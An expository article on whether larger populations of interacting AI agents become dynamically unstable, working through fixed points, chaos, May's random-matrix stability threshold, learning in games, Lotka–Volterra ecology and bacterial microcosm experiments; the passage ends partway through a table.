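# Does a Growing Population of Interacting AI Agents Become Dynamically Unstable?

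## What instability means in a population of adapting agents

A population of AI agents is a set of AI systems that act in a shared setting and respond to one another, such as trading programs in one market, shopping assistants that compare the same sellers, or language models that debate a question and then vote. The population is unstable, in the technical sense, when a small disturbance grows instead of dying out. For example, one trading program bids slightly high, the others react, and their reactions provoke more, so that the group ends up in a state it would not otherwise have reached or never settles.

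Two lines of theory, both based on the mathematics of dynamical systems, suggest that larger populations are more prone to instability. One began in ecology, where Robert May argued in 1972 that large random systems lose stability as the number of parts grows. The other concerns players who keep learning as they play games against each other.

### The state and the rule

A dynamical system is a set of quantities, called the state, and a rule for how they change over time. For AI agents, we have some choice about what to count as the state. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, divides the cases by whether the agents learn. If they don't, the state consists of their actions and the condition of their environment, and it changes according to their fixed strategies. If they do, the state also includes their strategies,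 which a learning algorithm updates at a pace that depends on settings such as the learning rate.

Language-model agents fit neither case neatly. Their weights usually stay fixed during a conversation, but their behaviour adapts because each new message is added to the text the model reads next (its context). In *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI*, Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow (2026) model a network of language models this way. In each round, one agent reads its original instructions, its own last answer and its neighbours' last answers, then writes a new answer that its neighbours will read in turn.

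The state can be much smaller than the agents' full transcripts. In a naming game, randomly paired agents try to settle on a common word. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) defines an agent's state in this game as only the words it recently proposed and received. If any agent can meet any other, we only need to track the fraction of agents that hold each possible memory. With two words and a memory of one round, there are five fractions (four for the combinations of proposed and received words, and one for an empty memory), however many agents there are. This is a mean-field theory, which replaces individual encounters with their average effect.

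### Fixed points, cycles and chaos

A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. It is stable if small disturbances die out. A short rule called the logistic map shows what else can happen. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and returns αx(1 − x), where α is a constant.

- At α = 2.5 there is a fixed point at 0.6. The slope of the rule there is −0.5, so each step halves a small disturbance and flips its sign. The fixed point is stable.
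- At α = 3.2 the fixed point has moved to 0.6875 and the slope is −1.2. Disturbances now grow by a fifth at each step. But x does not fly off: it ends up alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80. A repeating loop that draws in nearby states is a limit cycle.
- At α = 4 almost every starting value leads to a path that never repeats. Two starts that differ by a millionth have nothing to do with each other after about twenty steps. This is chaos: bounded motion that never repeats and in which tiny differences grow exponentially.

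The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which two nearby paths separate. It is about 0.69 per step at α = 4, so the gap between the paths doubles on average, and about −0.69 at α = 2.5, so the gap halves.

A positive Lyapunov exponent is not enough for chaos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the example of a rule that multiplies x by 1.1 at every step. Differences between starting values grow, but x also grows without limit and nothing folds the motion back on itself, so the result is a runaway, not chaos. Runaways, chaos and a fixed point giving way to a cycle are all forms of instability, but they require different evidence.

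### Two agents, then three

With several quantities, the Jacobian replaces the single slope. It is the matrix that describes how a small change in each quantity affects the rate of change (or the next value) of every quantity. Its eigenvalues determine whether a disturbance grows or decays along particular directions, and where they are complex, the disturbance also rotates. If the system changes continuously, a disturbance with eigenvalue λ evolves as e^(λt), so the fixed point is stable when every eigenvalue has a negative real part. If the system updates step by step, the disturbance evolves as λ^t, so every eigenvalue must have an absolute value below one. The test is inconclusive when the largest real part is exactly zero in the continuous case, or the largest absolute value is exactly one in the step-by-step case.

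Take two bidding programs, and let x and y be how far each one currently bids above its usual level:

x' = −x + ay

y' = −y + bx

The prime means "rate of change". The terms −x and −y represent self-regulation, which pulls each agent back towards its resting state. The numbers a and b are interaction strengths. The Jacobian has the rows (−1, a) and (b, −1), and its eigenvalues are −1 ± √(ab).

- With a = b = 0.5 they are −0.5 and −1.5. Every disturbance fades.
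- With a = b = 2 they are 1 and −3. If both programs start 0.01 above their usual bids, they reach 1 after about 4.6 units of time and keep going.
- With a = 2 and b = −2 they are −1 ± 2i. The first program follows the second, the second moves against the first, and the pair spirals back to rest. After one full turn about 4% of the disturbance is left.

Stability depends on the product ab, the strength of the whole loop. If one agent overreacts (a = 10) but its partner hardly responds (b = 0.05), the product is only 0.5 and the disturbance dies out.

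Stability also depends on timing. The third pair's reactions, harmless when the agents adjust gradually, become unstable if the pair acts in rounds and each program jumps straight to its response. The next x is then 2y and the next y is −2x, so the eigenvalues are ±2i, with absolute value 2, and the disturbance doubles every round.

These equations are a simplified form of the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson's model of arms races, in which each country arms in response to the other and "fatigue" holds it back. Richardson described his equations as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that three countries can be unstable together even if each pair is stable. For example, if every agent responds to every other with strength 0.6, two agents have a leading eigenvalue of −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, which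 is stable, but three have −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, which is unstable. If each agent instead divides a total responsiveness of 0.6 among all the others, the leading eigenvalue stays at −0.4 for any number of agents. Adding agents therefore destabilises this model only if it also increases each agent's total responsiveness.

Smith also warns against inferring interaction from a growth curve alone. Two countries' arms can grow exponentially because of processes inside each country, without either reacting to the other.

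### Games and equilibria

Much of the theory about adapting agents describes their interaction as a game, consisting of a set of players, the actions available to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. A player's strategy is the probability with which it chooses each of its actions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

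In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2, because the opponent can exploit any bias towards one side.

That fact about incentives leaves open whether players who learn will ever reach the equilibrium. Under the replicator dynamics, a standard learning rule that shifts probability towards actions that earn more than average, their strategies circle the equilibrium forever without reaching it. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) shows that the strategies' averages over time do converge to it, so an observer who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude that the players had settled. Economists and game theorists have proposed dozens of learning processes meant to lead to Nash equilibria, but according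 to *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), they fail to converge in general games. Convergence guarantees mostly cover classes of games with special structure.

### Four things that resemble instability

Random noise can make a stable population look unstable. When agents choose their words or actions partly by chance, their behavior keeps fluctuating, and two runs from the same start will differ. The clean way to distinguish noise from instability is to remove the randomness and then change the starting conditions slightly. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim did this with committees of five language-model agents in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026). On hardware they controlled, exact reruns were identical, but rewordings that kept the meaning still made the committees' preferences diverge.

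Instability is harder to distinguish from noise when the two occur together. *Beliefs and Cooperation* describes a group of ten agents who decide whether to cooperate using delayed information. The equations predict regular oscillation, but in a group this small, chance makes the oscillation irregular. Someone who saw only the record of the group's behaviour could easily mistake it for noise around a steady state.

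A population can also settle into a bad outcome and stay there. Krishnamurthy and colleagues classify each agent's latest answer as correct, uncertain or hallucinated (made up), and prove that a simplified model of the population converges to the same mix of answers from any starting point. The proof requires that an agent always has at least some minimum probability ε of switching from any kind of answer to any other, and that these probabilities do not respond too strongly to the current mix. The second condition limits how strongly agents interact and does not depend on the number of agents. The first means that the hallucinated share can never settle below ε. It can settle far above ε, and the population would still pass every test of stability.

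Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that a cycle does not necessarily harm anyone, but it can remove a property that someone was relying on. Their example is automated bidding in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the best policy is to bid one's true value. Bidding agents that keep adapting may never settle on bidding their true values.

Some systems have several steady outcomes. For example, x' = x − x³ has stable fixed points at 1 and −1 and an unstable one at 0, so a path that starts at 0.001 goes to 1, while one that starts at −0.001 goes to −1. The two paths separate exponentially at first, as they would in chaos, but each then settles at a fixed point and stays predictable. A naming game can have this form, with one stable consensus for each word. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) applies the Jacobian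 test to such consensus states, in which all agents hold the same memory.

The committees of Shimao and colleagues are hard to classify. Over 20 rounds, small rewordings led to growing separation and often to a different final recommendation. Chaos would produce that, but so would a committee that happened to start near the dividing line between two settled verdicts. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026), on a similar five-agent committee, gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously, because a small internal displacement is unlikely to change the next token (the next piece of text) when the top-scoring token is far ahead of the alternatives. Sensitivity would then be concentrated at near-ties. Twenty rounds is probably too short to tell the two explanations apart.

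A one-off cascade is a disturbance that grows and causes damage before it dies away. The two-agent equations produce one when a = 10 and b = 0, so that the first agent reacts strongly to the second and the second does not react to the first. Both eigenvalues are −1, so the fixed point is stable. But if y starts at 1 and x at 0, x climbs to nearly 3.7 before it falls back. Researchers call this short-term amplification reactivity. *Bridging the Gap between Reactivity, Contraction and Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents* (2024) extends the concept to nonlinear systems that update in steps.

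*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, gives an example on the boundary between a cascade and instability. A seller cuts a price slightly, and a large population of shopping agents switches to that seller all at once. This alone is a cascade. If the seller then responds to the rush and the agents respond to that, they form a feedback loop, and the eigenvalues can change sign. The framework uses "destabilising dynamics" for agents that act in unison, which is broader than the technical sense.

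The 2010 flash crash, in which the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, is hard to classify for the same reason. Hammond and colleagues present it as a feedback loop among trading algorithms, but note later work that found the algorithms contributed to the crash without causing it. Prices recovered much of the loss that afternoon. That fall and recovery could have come from a stable but highly reactive market hit by a large outside shock, or from a market that was unstable for a few minutes.

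### How the question reached AI

The worry that populations of adapting agents may become unstable is older than language models. *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, which concerns software agents competing for computing resources, cites earlier studies in which competition combined with delays produced oscillations and chaos. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) later suggested, in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, that chaos may be the norm in complicated games with many players.

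Hammond and colleagues applied this work to advanced AI. They listed "destabilising dynamics" among seven risk factors for groups of AI agents, a category that includes feedback loops, cycles, chaos, phase transitions (abrupt changes in overall behaviour after a small outside change) and distributional shift (agents meeting conditions unlike those they trained on). They wrote that chaotic dynamics "can become the norm as the number of agents increases". They knew of no observations of such dynamics in the frontier AI systems of the time, but proposed ways to monitor and stabilise populations in advance.

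The first claim is about mathematical models of learning. According to the report itself, research had mostly examined small, abstract games with simple learning algorithms, and how far the results extend to deployed systems was an open question. The results are harder to extend to language models. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that words like "trajectory" and "attractor" fit a model that repeatedly processes its own output. It also argues that the classical stability theorems assume smoothness conditions that nobody can verify for a rule that turns text into text.

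Chaos has a rigorous meaning only for deterministic systems, but a deterministic committee with a limited context window cannot, strictly speaking, be chaotic. It has finitely many possible states, so it must eventually repeat one and cycle from then on. The cycle could be so long that this makes no practical difference, and it seems more useful to ask whether small differences grow over the rounds that a committee actually runs.

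There has been new evidence on that narrower question since 2025. Shimao and colleagues found that differences grew even with all run-to-run randomness removed. They call the rate they measured an index of instability and say that it does not prove chaos. They studied committees of five agents, so their results don't show whether adding agents would make the differences grow faster.

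## May's argument that large random systems lose stability

The idea that adding parts makes a system less stable contradicted what most ecologists believed before 1972. In *Diversity/Complexity/Stability*, a commentary on May's paper, Dunne describes the conventional wisdom as "complexity begets stability" and traces it back to at least 1880.

MacArthur (1955), in *Fluctuations of Animal Populations and a Measure of Community Stability*, argued that food webs with more links are more stable. If one species becomes unusually common in a web with many links, many predators share the surplus and many prey species share the extra losses. If the species becomes rare, its predators have other things to eat. MacArthur measured stability as −Σ p log p, where p is the share of energy that takes each path through the web. A web with a single path scores zero, and a web with four equally used paths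 scores log 4.

This measure rises with the number of links partly because MacArthur listed that property among those a measure of stability should have, then chose a formula that has it. He also meant something different by stability: that an abnormal number of one species has little effect on the others, whereas May asked whether a disturbance eventually dies out.

### Gardner and Ashby's simulations

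Computer simulations provided the first serious evidence against the old view. Working under the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, Gardner generated random systems of two to ten parts in *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems* (1968). Every part was stable on its own, so only feedback loops between parts could make a system unstable. Gardner varied the share of possible links that were present, expecting more links to create more loops.

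Gardner and Ashby studied the stability of systems of 4, 7 and 10 parts in a 1970 paper. In systems of up to about six parts, the chance of stability fell gradually as the share of possible links present rose. In systems of ten parts, it dropped sharply at about 15% of the possible links, from nearly every system being stable to almost none.

Simulating much larger systems was hard, since an IBM 7094 took about 1.25 minutes to check a single ten-part system. Gardner guessed that the critical share of links would level off in larger systems, perhaps at around 10%, because a larger system offers more ways to add links without closing a loop. May's formula instead implies that the critical share keeps falling towards zero as systems grow.

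### May's premises

To test whether a fixed point is stable, we would normally need the system's equations, the location of the fixed point and the Jacobian there. May skipped the first two and treated the Jacobian itself as a random matrix. Let xᵢ be the distance of part i from its resting level (for example, how far a bidding program is above its usual bid), and let aᵢⱼ be the effect of part j on part i. Then

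xᵢ' = −d xᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other parts. The argument needs five premises:

1. The system has a fixed point and stays close enough to it for these linear equations to hold.
2. Every part has the same damping d. On its own, it would return to rest at that rate.
3. Each part responds directly to a fraction C of the others (the connectance).
4. The effects are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ (the spread, which serves as the interaction strength).
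5. d, C and σ stay the same as the number of parts, n, grows.

May set d to 1, which only fixes the unit of time. The only random step is drawing the matrix, after which the system is deterministic.

The fourth premise means that positive and negative effects balance on average, and that i's effect on j is independent of j's effect on i. May's formula holds without the fifth premise, but the conclusion that growth destabilises a system depends on it. If σ shrank in proportion to 1/√n, stability would put no limit on size. Ecologists have since disputed most of these premises.

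### From the premises to a limit on size

Allesina and Tang (2015), in *The stability–complexity relationship at age 40*, derive May's condition from a theorem about random matrices called the circular law:

1. Fill an n × n matrix with independent random numbers that have mean zero and standard deviation 1. If n is large, the eigenvalues spread evenly over a disk in the complex plane, centred on zero and with radius √n. The shape of the distribution makes no difference.
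2. Multiply every entry by σ. This multiplies every eigenvalue by σ, so the radius becomes σ√n.
3. Replace a random fraction 1 − C of the entries with zeros. The variance of an entry falls from σ² to Cσ², and the radius becomes σ√(nC).
4. Put −d in every position on the diagonal. This moves every eigenvalue to the left by d, so the disk is now centred on −d.
5. The rightmost point of the disk is at −d + σ√(nC). The fixed point is stable if this is negative.

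The condition for stability is therefore

σ√(nC) < d

The square root appears because random pushes partly cancel. Suppose every agent is one unit away from rest, and each responds to 100 others with effects of typical size 0.1. If all the effects had the same sign, each agent would receive a total push of 10. With random signs, the variances add, and the typical total is 0.1 × √100 = 1. Each agent's own damping pulls it back with strength d, and when the typical push exceeds d, the agents pass disturbances to one another faster than damping removes them. This argument is rough because the disturbances do not stay independent of the interaction matrix, but it gives the right threshold.

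With d = 1 and σ = 0.1, the condition becomes nC < 100:

- At C = 0.2, where each agent responds to a fifth of the others, the limit is 500 agents.
- At C = 1, where everyone responds to everyone, it is 100.
- At C = 0.2 and with σ doubled to 0.2, it is 125.

Interaction strength therefore matters more than agent count, in the sense that doubling σ does as much damage as quadrupling n.

The product nC is roughly the number of others that each agent responds to. Baron (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Random matrix theory* that stability depends on this number, not on population size as such. In this example, a thousand agents with 50 partners each are within the stability limit, while 200 agents who all respond to one another exceed it.

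The formula also answers Gardner's question. The critical connectance is d²/(nσ²), which halves whenever n doubles. If it is 15% at ten parts, it should be about 7.5% at twenty and under 4% at forty. May found that the formula differed from Gardner and Ashby's simulations by no more than 30%, even for systems of four parts.

May suggested that arranging the links in blocks would make a system more stable. He used Gardner and Ashby's figures to compare two kinds of 12-species system. Almost none were stable when 15% of the possible links were placed at random, but about 35% were stable when the species formed three separate blocks of four, with 45% of the possible links present within each block. The formula does not predict this difference, because nC is 1.8 in both cases (12 × 0.15 and 4 × 0.45). The difference seems to come from the blocks' small size, since the transition is gradual in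 a four-part system and many such systems stay stable beyond the limit. Using separate blocks of several hundred parts, with the same nC, should add almost no stability.

### When effects come in related pairs

In many interactions, the effect of i on j is related to the effect of j on i. Predators benefit from prey but harm them. Two trading programs that imitate each other push each other in the same direction. The correlation ρ between the two effects in a pair is negative if they tend to have opposite signs and positive if they tend to have the same sign.

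Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, showed that such pairing turns the disk into an ellipse. Its half-width is σ√(nC)(1 + ρ) and its half-height is σ√(nC)(1 − ρ). For a system that changes continuously, only the width matters, so the condition becomes

σ√(nC)(1 + ρ) < d

In the running example with C = 0.2, a correlation of −0.5 raises the limit from 500 agents to 2,000, while a correlation of +0.5 lowers it to about 222.

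Their example uses d = 1, σ = 0.5 and C = 0.1. Random networks violate the stability condition once they have 41 species, predator–prey networks once they have 303, and networks in which both effects in a pair always have the same sign once they have 15. The effects are equally large in all three types, and we could turn one type into another by shuffling the same numbers into different pairs.

The two-agent equations show why, since a pair with opposite signs spirals back to rest however strong the effects are. *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (Thorne, 2026) gives an explanation that works for any number of parts. It splits each pair of effects into a shared part, (aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ)/2, and an opposed part, (aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ)/2. The opposed part moves a disturbance from one agent to another without changing the sum of its squares, so only the shared part can make that sum grow. If ρ were exactly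 −1, there would be no shared part, and the system could be stable at any size.

This result requires the pairs to be scattered at random. With C = 0.1 and damping four times the spread, Allesina and Tang's simulated predator–prey networks stayed mostly stable up to 1,201 species. When the links followed the niche model, a standard model of who eats whom, the networks stayed mostly stable only up to 461.

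The other is that the agents have to adjust gradually. Suppose they instead act in rounds and jump straight to their responses, which was enough to destabilise the third pair of bidding programs. The ellipse is then centred on zero, and every point in it must lie within a distance of one from zero. Stability therefore depends on the ellipse's longer axis, and the condition is σ√(nC)(1 + |ρ|) < 1. With σ = 0.1 and C = 0.2, a correlation of −0.5 reduces the limit on n from 500 to about 222, whereas under gradual adjustment the same correlation would raise it to 2,000. Language-model agents often act in rounds, so opposed reactions may be less of a safeguard for them than for predators and prey.

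### When the average effect is not zero

If the effects have an average of μ instead of zero, each row of the matrix adds up to about −d + (n − 1)Cμ. When all the agents move by the same amount, each receives a push of roughly this sum times that amount, so the matrix has a separate eigenvalue close to the sum. The other n − 1 eigenvalues stay in a disk, which shifts only slightly.

The separate eigenvalue grows with n because pushes in the same direction add up. The arms-race example, which became unstable with a third country, is the extreme case, where the interaction strengths have a positive mean and no spread.

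Even a small average effect can make the system unstable. With d = 1, σ = 0.1, C = 0.2 and μ = 0.02, the average effect is a fifth of the spread, but the row sum reaches zero at about 250 agents, half the limit of 500 set by the spread alone. In general, the mean limits the population to about d/(Cμ) and the spread limits it to d²/(Cσ²). The mean sets the lower limit whenever μ is greater than σ²/d, which is 0.01 here.

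According to Baron, the separate eigenvalue emerges from the disk only when nCμ exceeds σ√(nC), which happens at about 125 agents in this example. Below that size, only the spread appears to matter. A negative μ moves the separate eigenvalue to the left, which is harmless if the agents adjust gradually, but agents that act in rounds can still overshoot.

There are thus two ways to lose stability, and they look different.

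- **Spread-driven instability** occurs when the edge of the disk or ellipse crosses into positive territory. In Baron's simulations the system then oscillates with growing swings. Some agents move up while others move down, and the average changes little.
- **Mean-driven instability** occurs when the separate eigenvalue crosses. The agents leave the fixed point together, at an exponential rate and without oscillating.

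Someone monitoring only the average bid in a market would quickly notice a mean-driven instability but could miss a spread-driven one. The absence of oscillation is a less reliable sign that an instability is mean-driven. If ρ = 1 and the mean is zero, every eigenvalue is real, so a spread-driven instability doesn't oscillate either.

Negative correlation between the paired effects is a weaker remedy for mean-driven instability than for spread-driven instability. Correlation adds a term to Baron's formula for the separate eigenvalue, but that term does not grow with n. In the example with μ = 0.02, setting ρ to −0.5 raises the mean-driven limit only from 250 to about 310 agents, while it quadruples the spread-driven limit. For mixed populations, it therefore matters whether a new type of agent changes the spread of reactions, their average, or both.

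### What May's argument proves

May's paper did not contain a complete proof. He used the style of argument that the physicist Eugene Wigner had applied to symmetric matrices, in which aᵢⱼ always equals aⱼᵢ, and acknowledged in a footnote that his own matrices are generally not symmetric.

Cohen and Newman (1988), in *Dynamic Basis of Food Web Organization*, called the criteria "erroneous for May's model", based on two of their own earlier papers. But they obtained a similar threshold for a related model in which time moves in steps, every part affects every other, and a new matrix is drawn at random at each step. Under fairly general conditions, large systems of this kind are stable if nσ² stays below one and unstable if it stays above one. Feng, Shcherbina and Tirozzi (2006), in *Dynamical behavior of a large complex system*, presented their theorems on linear systems with random interactions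 as the answer to a question that had been open for 30 years.

The most general form of the circular law dates from 2010. It describes where the bulk of the eigenvalues lie, but a single eigenvalue outside the bulk can make a system unstable. Allesina and Tang's review therefore adds the condition that the effects have a finite fourth moment, which means that extremely large effects must be rare enough. The number of partners, nC, must also keep growing with n. When each of 1,000 parts has only seven partners, for example, the review shows that the eigenvalues fill a shape with four points instead of a disk.

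Under these conditions, when n is large, almost every matrix is stable below the threshold and unstable above it. Because this result is probabilistic, a particular large system, especially a designed one, can still be stable well beyond the limit. The threshold is also less sharp in smaller systems. In Allesina and Tang's simulations with C = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and d = 1, at least half of the random systems were still stable at 50 species, although the formula gives a limit of 40.

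Thorne interprets May's result as describing how stability typically fails in systems without structure, and proposes testing the actual matrix where we have one. If the largest eigenvalue of the shared part is below the weakest damping of any agent, the system is certainly stable. This test is stricter than necessary, because it also rules out disturbances that grow for a while before they fade. For random matrices with uncorrelated effects, the largest eigenvalue of the shared part is about √2 × σ√(nC), which passes 1 at about 250 agents in the running example. Between 250 and 500 agents, a typical system is therefore reactive, so a one-off cascade is possible even though the fixed point is still stable.

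May's argument also applies only near a fixed point, which May assumes exists. Allesina and Tang note that when a fixed point loses stability, the system might start to cycle, move to another steady state, lose a few species or change more drastically. The linear equations cannot distinguish these outcomes, because beyond the threshold the disturbance in them grows without limit.

For the same reason, the argument does not establish chaos, which requires something to keep the motion bounded. Baron mentions a neural network model in which the eigenvalues of a random matrix determine when a quiet state gives way to chaos, but the chaos in that model also depends on nonlinear terms that limit how active each neuron can become.

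## Which premises of May's argument fail, and what laboratory ecosystems show

The mathematics behind May's threshold is settled, so the remaining dispute is whether real systems meet its premises. According to Thorne, decades of criticism have not closed the debate.

### Real interactions have structure

Many of May's critics objected to his use of a random matrix. Who eats whom is not random, and they argued that realistic structure makes an ecosystem more stable. Thorne's test, which builds on a method Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892, avoids this objection by using the actual matrix.

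Give every agent i a positive weight pᵢ and add up the weighted squares of the distances from rest:

V = Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ²

If V decreases over time from every state except equilibrium, the disturbance must die out, so weights that make V decrease this way are a certificate of stability. A more general V also includes products such as x₁x₂, and a certificate of this kind exists exactly when every eigenvalue has a negative real part. Computers have been able to search for such certificates efficiently since 1994.

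The simplest certificate sets every weight to 1, which makes V the sum of squares. Equal and opposite effects between two agents then cancel in V's rate of change. If one agent pushes another up with strength 5 and the second pushes the first down with strength 4.8, damping only has to exceed (5 − 4.8)/2 = 0.1.

Unequal weights can certify systems that equal weights miss. The earlier pair of bidding programs with a = 10 and b = 0.05 is stable, but half the sum of its effects is about 5, far above the damping of 1, so equal weights fail. Weighting y² 200 times as heavily as x² works. With V = x² + 200y², the rate of change is

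V' = −2x² + 40xy − 400y²

which is negative unless x and y are both zero. The certificate also gives a speed, since √V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−0.29t). Thorne suggests using this guaranteed rate as a measure of resilience, because two stable systems can recover at very different speeds.

Thorne concedes that this reframes May's result but does not refute it. A certificate applies to one particular matrix and does not establish what happens as a population grows. If effects within pairs balance only approximately, the unbalanced part of a random matrix still grows with √n, so this kind of structure postpones the limit on population size without removing it. In the running example (C = 0.2, σ = 0.1, d = 1), a correlation of −0.9 between paired effects raises the equal-weight certificate's typical limit from about 250 agents to about 2,500.

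### Interactions may weaken as the population grows

May's limit on size disappears if σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. To see why, write σ = s/√n, where s is a constant. Then

σ√(nC) = (s/√n) × √(nC) = s√C

The n cancels, so the condition for stability is s√C < d for any number of agents. With s = 1 and C = 0.2, the left side is about 0.45 for a hundred agents or a million.

Many theoretical papers assume this dilution. Baron gives matrix entries a variance of 1/n, which keeps the eigenvalues of a large matrix inside a circle of radius one. *Microbiome association diversity reflects proximity to the edge of instability* (Calvo, Roig and colleagues, 2026) does the same in a model of microbial communities, so its stability threshold doesn't depend on system size. This scaling is used for mathematical convenience, because it gives the eigenvalues a definite limiting shape, and it isn't evidence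 that real interactions weaken as a system grows. If they don't weaken, s = σ√n rises with every added part, and the system crosses the threshold as May argued.

Whether dilution is realistic depends on what each agent responds to. An agent that responds to the average of everyone else's bids gives each bid a weight of about 1/n. With that weight, σ√(nC) falls as the population grows, while nCμ, the push from a non-zero average effect, stays constant. If the weight shrank only as 1/√n, nCμ would still grow as √n. An agent that responds to the total of everyone else's bids does not dilute them at all.

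Language-model agents could be somewhere in between. An agent that reads a hundred messages probably gives most of them little weight, but one alarming message might change its answer as much as it would in a group of five. We could measure this in groups of different sizes by changing one agent's message and seeing how much another agent's answer changes.

### The fixed point has to exist

May assumed a fixed point. In ecology it also has to be feasible, which means that every species has a positive abundance. The usual way to study this is the random Lotka–Volterra model:

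Nᵢ' = Nᵢ(1 − Nᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼNⱼ)

Nᵢ is the abundance of species i, and it would settle at 1 if the species lived alone. The random number αᵢⱼ measures how strongly species j suppresses species i, so a negative value means j helps i.

If two species have α₁₂ = 0.5 and α₂₁ = 1.5, the only equilibrium where neither population is zero is N₁ = 2 and N₂ = −2, which is impossible because a population cannot be negative. Instead, species 2 dies out and species 1 settles at N₁ = 1.

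With many species, such extinctions leave a community whose interactions no longer look random. Bunin (2016), in *Interaction patterns and diversity in assembled ecological communities*, compared the survivors with the pool they came from. The survivors competed less with one another on average, and their interactions were correlated even though those in the pool were not. When Bunin replaced the survivors' interactions with a fresh random draw from the pool, only some of the species persisted. Giving the new interactions the same distribution of strengths as the survivors' barely helped. Almost all the species persisted once the new interactions also followed the survivors' pattern, in which pairs of abundant species tend to suppress each other less.

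So the surviving community violates May's premise of independent random effects, even if the species pool satisfies it. It also violates his premise of equal damping, because in the Jacobian at the fixed point, the abundance Nᵢ multiplies both the damping of species i and every effect on it. Rare species therefore return to equilibrium slowly, but they also respond weakly to other species.

Bunin selected communities only by requiring positive abundances and resistance to invasion by the excluded species. The resulting fixed points were generally stable where the model had a single equilibrium, even though stability was not required.

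It is unclear how much of this protection carries over to AI agents. An owner may switch off a trading program that loses money, which resembles extinction, but a committee of five language models keeps all five however poorly they work together.

### What follows the loss of stability

The Lotka–Volterra model also covers what May's linear equations leave out. When the pool is large and paired effects are uncorrelated, its behaviour depends mainly on the scaled spread, √S × std(α), where S is the number of species in the pool and std(α) is the standard deviation of the interaction strengths. Bunin describes three regimes:

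- **One equilibrium.** The community reaches the same stable state from any starting abundances.
- **Many attractors.** The outcome depends on the starting point or the order in which species arrive, and may be a stable state, a cycle or chaos.
- **Unbounded growth.** Abundances grow without limit, and the equations probably stop describing anything real.

According to the supplement to *Transition from global stability to multiple attractors in microcosms*, a later experiment with bacteria, the first regime changes to the second when the scaled spread reaches √2, apart from a small correction for the mean. Half the pool survives at that point. This fits May's formula if we apply it to the survivors, whose scaled spread is √2 × √½ = 1, exactly the damping. Applied to the whole pool, the formula would put the limit at 1, so extinction lets the pool be twice as large before stability fails.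 In the 100-species simulations in *Numerical implementation of dynamical mean field theory for disordered systems* (2019), a community with a spread of 1 settles, while one with a spread of 2 does not.

In *Fragile vs robust Multiple Equilibria phases in generalized Lotka-Volterra model*, Louis-Sarrola and Ros (2026) find two versions of the region with many attractors. The two versions differ in how equilibria that are stable among the species present respond when absent species are reintroduced.

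Whether fluctuations last depends on whether the system can keep its members. In *Complex interactions can create persistent fluctuations in high-diversity ecosystems*, Roy, Barbier and colleagues (2020) simulated 250 species, each interacting with about an eighth of the others. The interaction strengths had a standard deviation of 0.45, so σ√(nC) started at about 2.5, well above the damping of 1. In a single well-mixed patch, the populations swung over many orders of magnitude and species died out. These extinctions reduced the diversity that had caused the instability, so the swings weakened and the survivors reached a stable fixed point.

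Roy and colleagues then linked eight patches by migration and made the interactions slightly different in each (the correlation between patches was 0.95). The fluctuations now continued throughout the simulation, about 100,000 time units, and the number of species stopped falling. A species that crashed in one patch could return from another where it was doing better. The fluctuating community held about 80% more species than a stable one with the same interactions and migration. Too much migration would synchronise the patches and remove this protection.

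When operators restart every failed AI agent, the restarts may work somewhat like migration, because they preserve the population and with it the interactions that caused the failures. Nobody seems to have tested this analogy.

Lasting fluctuations don't depend on the exact form of the Lotka–Volterra equations. In *Dynamical persistence in high-diversity resource-consumer communities*, Dalmedigos and Bunin (2020) find them in models where species compete for explicit resources, once coexisting species outnumber resources. In some models the fluctuations are chaotic. Calvo and colleagues simulated 1,000 species and found a positive Lyapunov exponent, but only in a narrow band just beyond May's threshold. When interaction strengths varied even more, the populations grew without limit.

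An ecosystem can also fail May's stability test without collapsing. Rohr, Bersier and Arditi (2025), in *Will a large complex model ecosystem be viable?*, ask whether any species survive in the long run, rather than whether all of them stay near their original levels. By that standard, more complex model ecosystems do better, mainly because helpful interactions create niches for other species.

### Tests with bacteria

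In 2022 Jiliang Hu, Jeff Gore and three colleagues tested the predicted regimes in *Emergent phases of ecological diversity and dynamics mapped in microcosms*. As MIT News' *What drives ecosystems to instability?* describes, they assembled communities of 2 to 48 species of bacteria and strengthened the interactions by adding nutrients. Better-fed bacteria grow to larger numbers and change their environment more, for instance by acidifying it.

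As either the number of species or the interaction strength rose, the communities went through three phases. At first all species coexisted stably, then some died out and the rest remained stable, and finally the populations fluctuated persistently. In *Distinct dynamic phases observed in bacterial microcosms*, a commentary by researchers outside the team, Aparicio and Liu (2023) stress that communities generally lose species before they lose stability.

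The two boundaries between these phases slope the same way, because a larger pool needs weaker interactions to stay on the stable side. For the boundary where fluctuations or alternative states appear, the Lotka–Volterra model gives actual numbers. Suppose the interaction strengths are spread evenly between zero and twice their mean, where a strength of 1 means that another species suppresses you as much as your own does. The critical mean strength is then:

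| Species in the pool | Mean strength at which stability fails |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.41 |
| 24 | 0.33 |
| 60 | 0.24 |

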